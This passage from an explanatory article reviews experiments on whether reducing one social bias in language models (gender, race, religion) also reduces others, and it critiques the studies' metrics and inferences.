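Retraining on gender reduced race bias by 28% and religion bias by 36%. Retraining on religion itself reduced religion bias by about the same amount. Retraining on race also reduced gender and religion bias. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the biases are positively correlated.

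The last row fits a common cause less well. Retraining on religion reduced religion bias by 36% but left race bias almost unchanged and made gender bias slightly worse. If all three biases had one cause and each retraining weakened it, each retraining should have reduced all three. Perhaps retraining on religion corrected something specific to religion, while retraining on gender corrected something more general.

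Part of the spillover could also come from the data. Some comments mention more than one kind of identity, so a program trained to treat comments about women more fairly will also be trained on some comments about Black women. That would reduce both gender and racial bias even if the program had learned them separately.

Cheng and colleagues also report that retraining on all three at once lowered total bias to 30.65, compared with 79.86 for gender alone. These totals are not comparable because they calculated the first from each group's distance to the average for its own category (such as all racial groups) and the second from the distance to the overall average.

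### Word embeddings

In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained *word embeddings* on about 56 million sentences from Reddit. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and related words have similar lists. To reduce gender bias, they found the direction that separates words like "he" and "she", then removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "doctor". They measured bias by the average distance between words for a group, such as "Muslim", and words that should have no link to it, such as "terrorist", so higher values mean less bias.

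This time there was no spillover. Removing gender bias raised the race score only from 0.892 to 0.894, whereas removing race bias directly raised it to 0.925. The religion score fell from 0.859 to 0.857 after either gender or race debiasing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the method and the measure both rely on fixed word lists, which don't overlap between identities. The experiment could therefore hardly have found spillover, so its absence is weak evidence that the biases have separate causes.

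When they removed gender bias and then race bias, the first removal interfered with the second, and the race score ended at 0.892, where it had started. This seems to be an effect of the procedure rather than a negative correlation between biases, as they describe it, because each bias was easy to reduce on its own and neither removal made the other bias noticeably worse. If the two biases had been opposed, removing the first should have raised the second immediately.

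### Newer experiments disagree

The results since then range from frequent harm to broad improvement.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried to reduce bias on gender, race, religion or profession in ten models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used four techniques:

- removing a bias direction from one of the model's layers
- removing it from the last five layers
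- editing some of the model's weights
- adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes

The researchers measured all four biases after each of the 160 experiments. The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Untargeted biases became significantly worse in 31.5% of their measurements.

Their score combines bias with coherence, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean more bias. In the test they used, a model reads a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and assigns probabilities to a stereotyped continuation, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one. The combined score is

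coherence × (the smaller of the stereotype score and 100 minus it) ÷ 50

where coherence is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a relevant continuation to the unrelated one, and the stereotype score is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype. Suppose a model starts with a coherence of 95 and a stereotype score of 60. Its combined score is 95 × 40 ÷ 50 = 76. If an intervention lowers coherence to 80 and the stereotype score to 55, the combined score falls to 80 × 45 ÷ 50 = 72, even though the bias has halved.

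The low success rate in reducing the target bias is a bigger problem for finding a common cause. If an intervention on gender doesn't reduce gender bias, a change in religion bias afterwards can't show whether the two are linked, so the relevant experiments are those that reduced the target bias. Chand and colleagues plot the changes in the stereotype score alone, and in many cases the score fell for the target and rose for another bias. This is evidence against a single cause of all four biases. The measurements for religion are noisy, though, because the test has only 78 items on religion, so each one moves the score by 1.3 points.

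*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. Their method generates prompts that differ only in the group they mention, then trains the model to make the same predictions for all of them. They trained three small English models and two French ones on gender and race only, then tested them on nine types of bias. They scored the models as in the Twitter study described earlier, with 50% as neutral.

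Across the five models and the seven untargeted types of bias, 26 of 35 scores moved closer to 50 and nine moved further away. The average distance from 50 fell from 12.0 points to 9.7. In BERT, one of the English models, the score for religion moved closer to 50, from 71.4 to 43.8, but the score for age moved further away, from 55.2 to 63.2. Lan and colleagues suggest that different social biases are probably "intrinsically correlated" in these models.

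The targeted scores complicate that reading, because they moved closer to 50 in 7 of 10 cases, no more often than the untargeted ones. In the English model ALBERT, the race score moved slightly away from 50, from 51.4 to 53.5, while the disability score improved from 86.7 to 75.0. A reduction in race bias can't have caused that improvement, because there was no reduction. The training may instead have made the models less sensitive to descriptions of people in general. Scores that start far from 50 also have more room to move towards it than away, so almost any retraining could have produced some of the 26 improvements.

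### A model that answers more often

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found both kinds of spillover in the same experiment. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,847 multiple-choice questions about gender, then tested them on other types of bias. One question describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and asks who is a good teacher. The ambiguous version gives no relevant information, so the right answer is "Not answerable". The clear version says that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the right answer is the man.

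With both versions combined, accuracy improved for every type of bias in all three models. On the ambiguous questions alone, however, accuracy fell for physical appearance in all three models, and Llama's also fell for sexual orientation (by 5.6 percentage points) and disability (by 4.0). Paraschou and colleagues conclude that making a model fairer on gender can worsen disparities elsewhere.

The clear questions suggest another explanation. These are the accuracies for physical appearance before and after the training on gender:

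| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

A model would produce this pattern if it began choosing a person more often and answering "can't tell" less often. It would get more clear questions right and more ambiguous ones wrong, whether or not its bias about weight had changed. The accuracy figures also don't show which person the model chose. If its extra wrong answers were split evenly between the overweight person and the thin one, it would be guessing more often without favoring either.

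Readiness to answer can't explain everything, because accuracy on race improved on both kinds of question in all three models. The training may have taught the models to recognize when a question about gender or race has an answer, without this skill transferring to questions about appearance. But even the improvements are hard to attribute to less bias, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark and had a similar format. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about the format. Some of the significance tests are also unreliable, since one *p*-value for Qwen appears as 1.611, and a probability can't exceed 1.

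### Why spillover is imperfect evidence

A change in a model's general behavior can make two unrelated biases shrink together. Suppose a medical model misses 10% of questions with no demographic label and 20% with either of two labels, for separate reasons. An engineer tries to correct the first bias, but the training only makes the model decline to answer a random half of all questions. If the auditor doesn't count refusals as errors, the error rates fall to 5% without a label and 10% with either one. Both gaps shrink from 10 points to 5, as though the two biases had a common cause. The auditor can detect this by measuring how often the model declines and by comparing ratios, since the model still errs twice as often with either label as without one.

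As a control, the engineer could also train a second copy of the model on the same number of questions in the same format, but about which of two cars is faster instead of which of two people is the better teacher. If bias on religion falls as much after training on the car questions as after training on the gender questions, the fall is not evidence that bias on religion is linked to bias on gender.

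A lack of spillover is ambiguous too. Suppose a model chooses cheaper drugs for both Black and low-income patients because it assumes that neither can pay. An engineer could train it to ignore the word "Black", which would correct the errors for Black patients but leave the assumption about money in place. The errors for low-income patients would continue, even though both sets of errors had the same cause. A test for a common cause therefore has to change the suspected cause, as the sentence about insurance does, and not just the answers for one group.

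This may explain much of the disagreement between the newer experiments. Lan and colleagues trained models to make the same predictions whichever group a sentence mentioned, and a method that broad could reduce several biases at once even if the models had learned each one separately. Most of the techniques Chand and colleagues tested were narrower, and most often failed to reduce even the bias they targeted. The two studies also used different scores. Neither result is a reliable guide to current models, which are far larger than those tested.

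These experiments also differ from an item-level audit in that they compare whole categories of bias, such as gender and religion, using different sentences for each. None measured whether a model failed on the same items under two labels and then tested whether correcting one set of errors corrected the other. In a study like that of Ji and colleagues, which has 190 pairs of labels, an auditor could reduce the errors under one label and check whether the errors under the other 19 fall in proportion to their original correlation with it. If they fell by about the same amount whatever the correlation, the correlation would be a poor guide to which biases share a cause.
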